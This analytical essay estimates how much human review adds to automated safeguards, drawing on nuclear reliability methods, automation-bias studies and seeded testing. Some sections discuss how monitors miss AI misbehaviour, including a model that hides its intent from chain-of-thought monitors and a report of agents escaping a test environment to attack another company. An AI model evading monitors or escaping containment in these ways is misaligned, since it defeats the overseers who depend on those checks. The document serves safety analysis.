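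On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched first one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warnings.

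These cases show that people can either defer to a machine or overrule it, even when lives depend on the decision. They also suggest what to investigate, since Petrov had a second source of information and a reason to find the warning implausible, while the Patriot crews had to decide quickly about a single aircraft. But neither case shows how often people defer. That would require a count of all the false alarms operators received, including those they rejected without incident and that nobody outside the unit heard about. Petrov is famous because he was right, but an officer who dismissed a genuine warning would have used the same independence of judgement with a very different result.

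Both cases also began with a false alarm, so they provide little evidence about whether an operator would notice an attack that the warning system had missed.

### Which results give a conditional error probability

To calculate a joint error probability, an analyst needs the human error rate on cases where the machine has failed. To explain that rate, the analyst also needs to know how people do on the same cases without the machine's output, and how they do on cases in general. Four of the studies supply at least part of this:

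| Study | All cases, person alone | Machine's failures, person alone | Machine's failures, person sees the output | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, unannounced events | 0.03 (assumed) | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Alberdi and colleagues, unmarked cancers | about 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Chanda and colleagues, wrong answers | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands allowed | 0.86 | 0.95 | not measured | 0.62 |

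The last column applies the THERP equation to the first column and the highest conditional rate the study measured. All four results are above the handbook's moderate level (0.14), and three are above its high level (0.5).

The figures have different causes. Skitka's is due entirely to deference, because the experimenters chose which events the aid would miss, and those events were no harder to see than the rest. Deference to the classifier plays no part in Anthropic's figure. In the other two studies, shared difficulty accounts for roughly half of the increase. The 0.20 for mammograms is Alberdi and colleagues' figure for ordinary screening practice. The cases in their study were unusually difficult, so 0.74 is probably too high for a typical mix of cancers.

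Only the first two rows concern a machine that failed to flag something while a person relied on it. One study tested students on a simulator, and the other tested readers using a program that is now more than 20 years old.

Dratsch and colleagues also measured a conditional error rate, which ranged from 54% to 80% depending on the radiologists' experience. But they measured it for wrong advice and had no baseline for radiologists working alone. The aneurysm study measured the response to false alarms. The trial of AI-trained physicians compared average scores, and the pathology study calculated its rate over all assessments instead of only those with wrong advice. Like Horowitz and Kahn's survey and the Patriot shootdowns, these results show that people sometimes defer to machines, but an analyst cannot use these results to calculate how often a reviewer would miss what a safeguard had missed.

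## How much independent credit can human review get alongside an automated AI safeguard?

Companies that run AI systems use automated safeguards (classifiers, monitors or filters) to block or flag harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Some also have people review part of the same material. Suppose a safeguard misses 1 harmful item in 100 and a reviewer working alone misses 1 in 10. An analyst who gives the reviewer independent credit multiplies the two rates and expects 1 harmful item in 1,000 to get through.

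The real figure depends on which items the reviewer sees and whether the reviewer knows the safeguard's verdict. The table compares four arrangements in which the safeguard and the reviewer can each block an item without the other's agreement.

| What the reviewer sees | Harmful items that get through, out of 10,000 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only flagged items | 100 | 1% |
| Everything, with the safeguard's verdict | 10 (ZD) to 55 (HD) | 0.10% to 0.55% |
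| A random 5%, blind | about 96 | 0.96% |
| Everything, blind | 10 if the misses are independent, more if the same items are hard for both | 0.10% or more |

### The reviewer sees only flagged items

Out of 10,000 harmful items, the safeguard flags 9,900 and misses 100. The reviewer never sees those 100, so even a perfect reviewer would catch none of them. An analyst who multiplied the safeguard's miss rate by 0.1 to credit the review would understate the failure rate by a factor of ten.

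The usual purpose of this kind of review is to release harmless items that the safeguard flagged by mistake. That saves users a good deal of trouble, but it can also let harmful items through. If the reviewer can overrule the safeguard, and wrongly releases a fraction r of the harmful items it flagged, the failure rate is:

0.01 + 0.99r

With r at 1%, the rate almost doubles, to 2%. With r at 10%, it is 10.9%.

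In Anthropic's test of its programming agent, the testers approved 800 of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If they had been able to overrule the classifier, 916 commands would have run instead of 116. The testers never saw the classifier's warnings, which would presumably have made them refuse more often.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models is close to this arrangement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible concerns to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's tool use, the available reasoning and the sequence of events, and escalate likely violations of critical security boundaries to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams.

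Each automated stage can lose cases before a person sees them. If, hypothetically, the classifiers missed 1% of violations and the automated investigators wrongly dismissed 5% of the rest, staff would never see 5.95% of violations. An analyst therefore needs the miss rate of the whole automated chain, not just its first stage.

OpenAI reduces the other risk, that staff wrongly clear an alert, with a rule that they should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. A slow or uncertain reviewer will therefore tend to cause an unnecessary pause, and an escalated violation continues only if someone mistakenly decides that the alert is false. The rule does not address violations that the automated stages failed to escalate.

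### The reviewer sees everything, with the safeguard's verdict

A reviewer who also sees the unflagged items can catch the safeguard's misses. How many they catch depends on how much the "not flagged" label makes them check less carefully. The next table shows results from the THERP equations with N = 0.1. In the third column, either the safeguard or the reviewer can block an item. In the last column, the reviewer's decision is final.

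| Level | Reviewer misses an item the safeguard missed | Gets through if either can block | Gets through if the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZD | 10% | 0.10% | 10% |
| LD | 14.5% | 0.145% | 9.6% |
| MD | 22.9% | 0.23% | 8.7% |
| HD | 55% | 0.55% | 5.5% |
| CD | 100% | 1% | 1% |

If either the safeguard or the reviewer can block an item, dependence between them raises the failure rate. At high dependence, adding the reviewer cuts the failure rate by less than half, even though the reviewer alone would find nine out of ten harmful items. In the experiments where people saw a machine's output, the degree of dependence ranged from 0.39 to 0.74, which would give a failure rate between 0.45% and 0.77% in this example.

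If the reviewer makes the final decision, greater dependence on the safeguard improves the result. The reviewer is ten times more error-prone than the safeguard, so a reviewer who ignores its verdict does worse than one who always accepts it. The last column uses the handbook's equation for success after a success, which puts the chance of wrongly clearing a correctly flagged item at (1 − a)N. The handbook's advice to choose the higher level of dependence when in doubt is therefore not cautious for a reviewer who can overrule the safeguard.

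Another difficulty is the amount of work needed to review items the safeguard doesn't flag. Suppose a service handles a million items, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the safeguard wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 10,980 items, and about 1 in 11 of these is harmful. The other 989,020 items include only 10 harmful ones, or about 1 in 99,000. At ten seconds each, reviewing the unflagged items would take about 2,750 hours, well over a year of full-time work. An independent reviewer would find nine of the ten harmful items, and a reviewer under high dependence would find four or five.

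A reviewer probably could not keep up a miss rate of 1 in 10 under these conditions. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and this reviewer might go for weeks without finding one. The rate of 1 in 10 probably comes from a test with many more harmful items. The figures in the table are therefore optimistic even if the analyst has chosen the right level.

### The reviewer sees a random sample, blind

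Blind review of a random 5% of items takes much less work, since the reviewer examines only 50,000 of the million. The reviewer doesn't see the safeguard's decision, so they can't defer to it. But of every 100 harmful items the safeguard misses, only about 5 will be in the sample. The reviewer catches 4.5 of those on average, so 95.5 of the 100 get through.

If the company reviews a fraction f of items, and the reviewer misses a fraction c of the safeguard's misses in the sample, the failure rate is:

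0.01 × (1 − f(1 − c))

With f at 5%, the result hardly depends on c. If the same items are hard for the reviewer and the safeguard, and c is 0.55 instead of 0.1, the rate rises only from 0.96% to 0.98%. A perfect reviewer would still leave it at 0.95%. These figures assume that the review takes place before the item can do any harm. A review the next day would prevent none of the harm from the items it finds.

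A sample is much better at revealing a repeated problem. Suppose someone sends 100 requests of a kind that the safeguard always misses. Each has a 5% chance of being in the sample, and the reviewer catches 90% of those in it. The reviewer then has about a 99% chance of catching at least one, after which the company can repair the safeguard and look for the rest. With only 10 requests, the chance is 37%. This benefit disappears if the reviewer can't recognise that kind of request either. A sample can also help the company measure the safeguard's miss rate, which is a separate benefit from stopping harmful items.

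### The reviewer sees everything, blind

Blind review of every item removes deference and leaves no gap in coverage, but shared difficulty remains. In an invented example, 1,000 of the 10,000 harmful items are hard:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Safeguard misses | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Both miss | 0.5 | 49.5 | 50 |

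The safeguard still misses 1% of the items overall and the reviewer 10%, but they both miss the same item in 0.50% of cases, five times the rate for independent checks. The degree of dependence is 0.44, a little below THERP's high level, even though the reviewer does not know the safeguard's verdict.

If instead all 100 of the items that the safeguard missed were easy for people, the reviewer would miss only 5 of them, and the failure rate would be 0.05%, half the figure for independence. So the reviewer could deserve either much less than independent credit or more, even with the same two miss rates. An analyst can tell which only by looking at the items that the safeguard misses.

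### Do the THERP levels apply to a person and a machine?

Applying THERP's dependence levels to a human reviewer and an automated safeguard is an analogy that hasn't been validated as a method. The weights for those levels rest on judgement even for people who work together in nuclear plants.

The equation transfers easily because the arithmetic is the same whether the first check is a person or a program. Some causes of dependence are also similar. A reviewer can trust a safeguard much as a checker trusts an experienced colleague, and two checks that use the same faulty written policy can fail together whether people or software carry them out. The levels are also useful as a warning against assuming independence. An analyst who has no measurements and refuses to use the levels will probably multiply the two rates, which assumes zero dependence without evidence.

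The guidelines for choosing a level transfer much less well. They depend on factors such as closeness and similar status, but a classifier has no status, and its distance from the reviewer is irrelevant. It would be better to ask whether the reviewer sees the classifier's verdict, whether both use the same evidence, and whether the classifier learned from examples these reviewers labelled, since it may then have learned to overlook the same things they do. The handbook gives no advice on how much any of these should raise the level.

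The scale also leaves out negative dependence, in which two checks miss the same item less often than independent checks would. Swain and Guttmann omitted it because plant staff usually cooperate, but that has no bearing on whether people and machines fail on different items. A classifier that has seen little text in a certain language might pass a threat that any speaker of the language would recognise. A person might overlook a password in a long file that a simple filter would find. Combinations like these could be negatively dependent.

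Limited evidence suggests that human and machine errors are not independent. Readers who worked without the computer's marks still missed far more of the cancers it had failed to mark than of those it had marked, and Anthropic's testers did worse than usual on the commands that its classifier allowed. These two cases do not establish that people and machines usually find the same items difficult.

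The order of the tasks is a small problem in the handbook's own cases, but it matters a good deal here because the two error rates differ by a factor of ten. With the safeguard first and the reviewer second, high dependence gives a joint error rate of 0.55%. With the reviewer first, the same equations give 0.1 × 0.505, or about 5%, which is impossible because the safeguard misses only 1% of harmful items in total. An analyst who uses the handbook's dependence levels for this pair should therefore put the safeguard first in the calculation, even if the reviewer looks at the item before the safeguard does.

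Finally, a company can replace a classifier overnight. The new version may have the same overall miss rate but miss different items. The level of dependence assumed for the old version may then be wrong, even though the reviewers have not changed.

### Adversaries

THERP treats errors as accidents. The plant and its equipment determine the proportion of hard tasks, and nobody chooses the tasks to make both checks fail. But some people who send harmful requests to an AI system look for ones that will get through.

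In the example with easy and hard items, the average item has a 0.50% chance of getting past both checks. If an attacker sends only hard items, the safeguard misses 9% of them and the reviewer misses 55%, so 5%, or about 1 in 20, get past both. That is ten times the average and 50 times the rate an analyst would calculate by assuming independence. The rate rises only because the attacker has changed the mix of items, since both checks are as good as before.

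Miss rates from a fixed set of test items are therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's chance of success. At a joint miss rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 varied attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and at 0.55% the chance is over 99%.

This calculation leaves out the defender's response. An attacker with a 1 in 20 chance needs 20 attempts on average, and each failed attempt could lead the company to suspend the account. That depends on someone connecting the attempts. A reviewer who judges each item in isolation may never notice that 19 of them came from the same person.

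### What developers claim for human review

Developers describe human review as one of several layers of protection, usually without quantifying its effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, lists human review with classifiers, automated detection and investigations as tools for monitoring a model after launch. The list gives no miss rate for any of these tools, alone or combined.

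OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with "appropriate safety margins". If OpenAI lowers any of these estimates because of human review, it must be making an assumption about what share of problems reviewers catch. Its framework suggests that this share cannot be constant, because the second of three tiers for loss of control includes models that can insert subtle flaws into software "that survive expert review". A miss rate measured on an earlier model would be too low for such a model.

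OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's multiple layers "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". Dependence here means reliance, which is different from dependence in HRA. A company can rely equally on four layers, and one cause can still defeat several of them.

The post explains that a monitor can detect cheating more easily when a model states its intention in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. If an automated monitor and a human investigator both depend on that reasoning, a model that leaves out its intention makes cheating harder for both to detect. Their error rates would then rise together from a common cause, even if neither knew what the other had concluded. A record of what the model did to a server would be a more independent source of evidence.

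Some developers want to make the argument for safety more explicit. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called that goal an aspiration and acknowledged that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

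Nuclear power sets a lower standard for human checks than that comparison implies. Its analysts write down each check, assign it a probability and state the level of dependence, so that others can dispute the figures, but the figures come largely from judgement. An AI developer could match this now, without waiting for better data, by stating what miss rate it assumes for its reviewers and why, though disclosing the assumption might embarrass the developer.

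In its proposed guidelines, OpenAI recommends that developers clean training data using both AI agents and manual review, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. How much the manual review adds would depend on whether people check all the data or only what the agents have marked. OpenAI also recommends live monitoring with high recall, meaning that the monitor finds a large share of the misaligned actions. A monitor that misses 1 in 100 such actions has a recall of 99%, but the article gives no target.

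The monitor would alert a reviewer on call and automatically pause the affected run. As with the alerts that OpenAI's staff already receive, the reviewer would see only what the monitor flags, so an analyst should give the reviewer no credit for catching what the monitor misses. The automatic pause is still valuable because it does not depend on how quickly the reviewer responds.

None of these accounts reports a reviewer's miss rate on the items that the safeguard missed, although the 95% rate for Anthropic's testers can be calculated from its published counts. If the classifier and the testers had each been able to block a command, the classifier alone would have let 11.0% of the commands run, and adding the testers would have lowered that to 10.4%.

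### Human oversight in law and in nuclear commitments

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It also calls for overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no maximum miss rate. Awareness is a weak remedy, since training about automation bias did not help the students in Skitka's study notice unannounced events.

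These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in 2025, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's account of the proposal, lists human oversight among the affected duties. The change became law in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a new start date of 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and border control. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I), the duties start in August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

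Article 14 comes closest to a rule about independence in its provision on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Working separately prevents the two people from influencing each other, but both still start from the machine's match. Suppose each person would accept a wrong match 10% of the time when comparing two photographs without a suggestion. Suppose also that seeing the machine's match raises this to 55%, as under high dependence. If the two people judge independently, they will both accept the same wrong match about 30% of the time. An analyst who treated all three checks as independent would expect 1%. To get closer to 1%, a police force could mix the match with photographs of similar people and ask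 each verifier to choose.

Governments have also promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment includes an estimate of how often the person deciding would be wrong.

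A person who reviews only the machine's warnings is more useful in nuclear early warning than in content filtering, because the most feared error is a false alarm that leads to a launch, and the reviewer sees the false alarms. The chance of catching one depends on what other evidence the reviewer has. Stanislav Petrov could compare the satellite warning with ground radar. An officer whose only information came from the system that raised the alarm would have much less reason to doubt it. Neither officer would be likely to notice an attack that every sensor had missed.

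### One in a million and one in a billion

The United States sets numerical limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion, which the Pentagon official Carl Walske issued in March 1968. In Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*, the nonproliferation researcher Philipp Bleek gives the limits as a one in a billion chance of premature detonation in a weapon's normal environment and one in a million in an abnormal one. The first limit covers a single weapon's lifetime. An abnormal environment might be a burning aircraft or a sinking submarine.

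Not every official standard includes these numbers. A US Department of Defense manual (2014) states four standards for nuclear weapon systems only in words. They require measures to prevent a nuclear yield in an accident, prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without authority, prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and ensure adequate security.

A second check can contribute very little to a limit of one in a million. Suppose a worker makes a dangerous error once in 100 tasks and each checker has a basic error probability of 0.1. The table gives the number of successive checkers needed to bring the joint probability down to each figure, if every checker has the same level of dependence:

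| Level | Reduction from each checker | Checkers needed for 1 in a million | Checkers needed for 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZD | 10 times | 4 | 7 |
| LD | 6.9 times | 5 | 9 |
| MD | 4.4 times | 7 | 11 |
| HD | 1.8 times | 16 | 27 |

Even these numbers are too favourable. The THERP draft gives no credit for a third checker on a routine task, so under its rules the joint probability never falls below 1 in 2,000. If all the checkers shared a mistaken belief, as at Minot, 27 of them would miss the error as easily as 4. The table also covers only a single task, while the limit of one in a billion applies to a weapon's lifetime, during which staff may handle it many times.

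The Minot flight did not breach these limits, because they concern detonation and the warheads did not detonate. Designers try to meet the limits mainly through the weapon's physical construction. Barriers isolate the parts that set off the explosion from stray electrical energy, and the arming system responds only to signals that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Certain essential parts are designed to fail in a fire before the barriers do, so the weapon can no longer detonate. The barriers work the same way whether or not the crew believes the weapon is unarmed.

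Physical safeguards can also share causes of failure, such as a fire that affects several at once. Engineers cannot confirm the resulting probabilities by counting accidents, because showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. They rely instead on physical analysis and limited testing of parts. *Nuclear weapon safety*, which summarises an expert panel's findings, reported that most weapons then in the US stockpile would need modification to meet the modern criteria unless they were retired. For some weapons, the data for a credible safety analysis did not exist.

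The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a barrier that limits what it can do regardless of what a monitor or reviewer decides. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and uses virtual machines and network barriers to contain them. But software barriers have a much worse record than the nuclear limits would allow. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on such containment alone. A human reviewer who halves the remaining risk may well be worth having in that situation. In the example at the start of this section, halving the risk would reduce the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, which is still 5,000 times a limit of one in a million.

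## How can dependence between checks be reduced and measured?

Reducing dependence can help more than finding a better checker, because dependence limits what any second check can achieve. But each of the usual ways of reducing it addresses only some of the causes.

Most of the advice rests on experience and reasoning. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, reviewed human checking for a British nuclear operator and found no evidence on how well the industry's standard kinds of check work. At the operator, two-person checks had become a superficial routine, and staff assumed that someone else would spot any errors.

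### Independent verification and peer checking

The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), which Watson and Sides quote, distinguishes peer checking, which is meant to prevent errors, from independent verification, which is meant to find errors that have already happened. In peer checking, two people work side by side and agree on an action before one of them takes it. In independent verification, a second person checks the finished work at a different time, away from whoever did it.

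The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) explains why the verifier should stay away during the work. Someone who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label, turn the valve and tick off the step will naturally assume the operator did it correctly, even if the operator misread the label. A verifier who comes later and reads the label afresh will probably notice the error.

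This separation is not always possible. A wrongly placed jumper (a temporary electrical connection) can shut down critical equipment at once, so checking it afterwards would be too late. In such cases, the Department of Energy recommends that the operator and verifier identify the component independently and agree on the action before the operator carries it out with the verifier watching. The identification can still be independent, but the operator may influence the verifier during the rest of the task.

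Verification also takes effort and can expose the verifier to radiation. The department therefore allows exemptions where a wrong position would not matter, where an operator would notice it immediately, or where the verifier would receive a significant dose. In the last case, staff should use another method, such as reading system flow or pressure. This may be more independent than a second visit to the valve because it uses different evidence.

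### New people and new information

Separating the checks in time and place mainly reduces deference. It can also move the second check away from a rushed shift, but it doesn't help catch a mistake in a procedure that both people follow. Delaying the second check also leaves any error in place until that check is done.

Whaley and Kelly argue that new information breaks dependence if it is strong enough to change someone's understanding of the situation, but simply bringing in a new person may not be enough. They cite the reliability analyst Anthony Spurgin, who considers actions closely connected when they stem from the same diagnosis of the same plant indications. By that test, the actions of two crews who have never met are closely connected if both crews make the same diagnosis from one faulty gauge.

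This argument draws on psychological theory and concerns whole human failure events, so it does not show how much it helps to have someone new do a simple check. But the Minot incident is consistent with the argument. The four groups were made up of different people, but looking through the window of an armed missile would have corrected any belief that the load was harmless.

Using a different method or source of information can therefore address causes of dependence that separation does not. This may be worthwhile even if the new method is less accurate. For example, a checker who repeats the worker's method, with a basic error probability of 0.1 and high dependence, would miss 55% of the worker's errors. A checker using a different method, with a basic error probability of 0.2 but low dependence, would miss only 24%.

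The dependence levels in that example are assumptions. Littlewood and Miller's software model supports the principle, but a plant would need to test whether its own two methods miss different errors. It would also have to pay for the second method and resolve disagreements between the two.

### Hiding the machine's or worker's answer

Watson and Sides warn that information passed to a checker can create a false expectation. A blind check prevents this, and in Cymek and Manzey's chemical task, second inspectors reduced their effort only when they could see the first result. However, a blind checker has to do the whole task, which nurses in the hospital trial of blind checks considered impractical on a busy ward. When the hidden answer comes from an accurate machine, the checker also loses useful help.

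A compromise is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's answer, though they can still change it afterwards. In Chanda and colleagues' test of CORA, the dermatology system, physicians answered alone first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. Because every physician answered alone first, the test cannot show whether doing so made them less likely to defer.

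The recorded answers can also be used to select cases for a third person to review. If a third person had reviewed every case where CORA and the first answer disagreed, they would have seen at least 48 of CORA's 92 errors.

The third person would also have seen about 171 cases where CORA was right and the physician was wrong. In total, at least 219 of the 736 decisions, or 30%, would have needed another review. Recording first judgements is therefore most useful when someone has time to resolve the disagreements.

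### Rotating pairs

Rotating checkers among operators could limit the trust between an operator and a regular checker, which Whaley and Kelly consider a likely source of dependence. It could also prevent weak operators from always having weak checkers.

Suppose half of the worker-checker pairs are strong and half are weak. In strong pairs, the worker errs with probability 0.002 and the checker misses 2% of errors. In weak pairs, the figures are 0.018 and 18%. If the pairs are fixed, the average probability that a worker errs and the checker misses the error is 0.00164. If the plant pairs workers with checkers at random, this probability falls to 0.001, because half of the weak workers' errors now go to strong checkers.

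The evidence that rotation reduces trust is indirect. Bertović's inspectors found about the same number of flaws whether or not they heard that their partner was highly experienced, and Cymek's partners were strangers. Rotation can't correct a belief that the whole staff shares. It also makes scheduling harder, and people no longer work with a regular colleague whose usual mistakes they know.

### Making errors less rare

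Checkers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, which can look like dependence on the worker. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

Several obvious remedies have failed in experiments, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image the person has not looked at (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Having two people search has produced mixed results.

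Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, they added 50 images with known targets and showed students each target after they responded. Students then found significantly more of the targets in the ordinary images. It made little difference whether the extra images came in a single block, with targets in half of them, or were scattered through the session, with targets in all of them.

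The planted images helped most with targets similar to those they contained. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted images. Eye tracking suggested that the planted images drew their attention to similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. A facility that planted only wrong valve positions might therefore do little to help checkers detect wrong labels.

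Planted errors take up working time and can increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that false alarms increased in Wolfe and colleagues' earlier test of the method, although they stayed rare in Becker and colleagues' first experiment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concludes that inserting test cases does not improve sensitivity over double screening. Test cases might still be cheaper than a second reader.

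### Why ordinary records are not enough

To find out whether any of these measures has worked, a plant needs to know how many of the errors missed by the first check are also missed by the second. A log of corrections records only the errors the second checker caught. Five corrections in a year could mean that the checker caught five of six errors or five of ten. A fall in corrections could mean that the worker has improved or that the checker is looking less carefully.

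Yang and Park plan to examine whether plants' incident reports could supply better data on dependence. Such reports can include errors that both people missed and that caused trouble, but they probably leave out many that a colleague quietly corrected.

Complete records of two blind checks are not enough to measure dependence, because they don't show how many errors both people missed. In the earlier example of easy and hard errors, two people check work with 1,000 errors. Both find the same 907, and each finds another 34 that the other misses. An analyst who assumes independence would estimate the number missed by both as 34 × 34 / 907, or about 1. The true number is 25. The estimate is wrong because it assumes the independence that the analyst wants to test.

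A thorough inspection of finished work could find the remaining errors, but only slowly. If 1 item in 1,000 contains an error that both people missed, inspectors would have to re-examine about 20,000 items to find 20 such errors.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test uses errors whose existence and location the testers already know. To measure dependence, testers can proceed as follows:

1. They collect errors that resemble real ones and pass them through the first check under normal conditions.
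2. They keep the errors that the first check misses and put them into the second checker's ordinary work, with the usual signature or machine verdict.
3. They record how many the second checker misses, and remove every seeded error before it can do harm.
4. They give comparable checkers the same errors without the first verdict, and a separate random sample of all the seeded errors to measure N.

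The fourth step helps separate the causes of dependence. If checkers miss more errors when they see the first verdict than when they work blind, the difference is due to deference. If checkers working blind still miss a larger share of the errors the first check missed than of those in the random sample, the same errors are hard for both checkers to catch.

Suppose a reviewer misses 9 of 20 errors that a safeguard missed. The observed miss rate is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 68%. If N is 0.1, the formula Yang and Park used gives a degree of dependence of 0.39. For the same N, the THERP levels give miss rates of 10% (ZD), 14.5% (LD), 22.9% (MD), 55% (HD) and 100% (CD).

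The result rules out zero, low and complete dependence and is consistent with high dependence. Moderate dependence falls just outside the interval, but with 8 misses instead of 9, the interval would run from 19% to 64% and include it. The test therefore does not clearly separate moderate from high dependence.

A claim of low dependence needs a much larger test. The table below shows roughly how many seeded errors are needed for the upper end of the 95% interval to fall below the next level's miss rate. With that many errors, a reviewer who is at the claimed level has about a four in five chance of passing.

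| Claimed level, with N = 0.1 | Level to rule out | Seeded errors needed | Most misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZD | LD | 450 | 50 |
| LD | MD | 200 | 33 |
| MD | HD | 20 | 6 |

A shorter test can rule out moderate dependence only if the reviewer does exceptionally well. Catching 15 out of 15 errors would be enough, but a reviewer with low dependence would do that only about one time in ten.

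These calculations treat N as known. If N were really 0.2, the predicted miss rates at low and moderate dependence would be 24% and 31%, and 9 misses in 20 would no longer rule out either level. Testers therefore need to measure N just as carefully, using errors that are equally rare.

The hardest part of measuring dependence can be finding enough errors that the first check misses. If the first check misses 1 error in 100, testers need to seed about 20,000 errors to get 200 misses. They can run that many through a classifier automatically, but not through a human worker. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, 1,053 sessions produced only 116 commands that the classifier missed.

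Testers could instead take errors at random and falsely mark them as approved. This measures deference but leaves out shared difficulty. In the earlier example of a safeguard and a blind reviewer, the reviewer misses 10% of all harmful items but 50% of those that the safeguard misses. If the reviewer ignored the false approvals, the measured miss rate would be 10%, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that there was no dependence.

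### Threat image projection

Airports run large seeded testing programmes. With threat image projection (TIP), an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether it was a projection. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to work on radar monitors and industrial inspectors, which the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

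Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many projections an airport needs to tell good screeners from poor ones. They judged how well the scores did this by their reliability, here the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people.

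A reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups, required 93 projections per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a low score can lead to retraining, required 357 in the first half-year and 728 in the last. No screener saw 728 projections in that last period. More projections were needed by then because average detection had reached about 90%, so screeners differed less. If 2.9% of bags have a projection, a screener must check about 3,400 bags to see 100 projections.

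Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's TIP score was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projections. An analyst who used a 10% miss rate from TIP would be assuming about half the 21% miss rate in the covert tests.

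Threat image projection (TIP) measures how often one screener misses a threat. It does not measure dependence between checks, because no earlier check has passed the bag. An airport with automated explosive detection could adapt the method by projecting only threats that the detector had missed and showing the screener the detector's "clear" result.

### Recognisable and easy errors

A seeded test underestimates the miss rate if checkers can tell which items were seeded. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged that 34% of the projections contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags.

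These screeners knew that every image contained a projection, and the researchers had taught them what flaws to look for. Screeners at work may therefore recognise a much smaller share. When asked first for a general impression, the screeners in the study judged only 14% of the images to look artificial.

If reviewers recognise seeded errors as tests, the estimate of dependence can be considerably too low. Suppose a reviewer would miss 45% of realistic seeded errors but recognises a third of them as tests and catches all of those. The measured miss rate would be 30%. With N at 0.1, the estimated degree of dependence would fall from 0.39 to 0.22.

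Familiarity causes a similar problem. Each of the two image libraries in Buser and colleagues' study held about 1,000 pictures but only about 250 different threats, each shown from four angles. Detection improved over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from skill and how much from familiarity. They recommend replacing the easiest images before average detection reaches 90%. Airports can also prepare images of whole bags in advance and discard any that look unrealistic.

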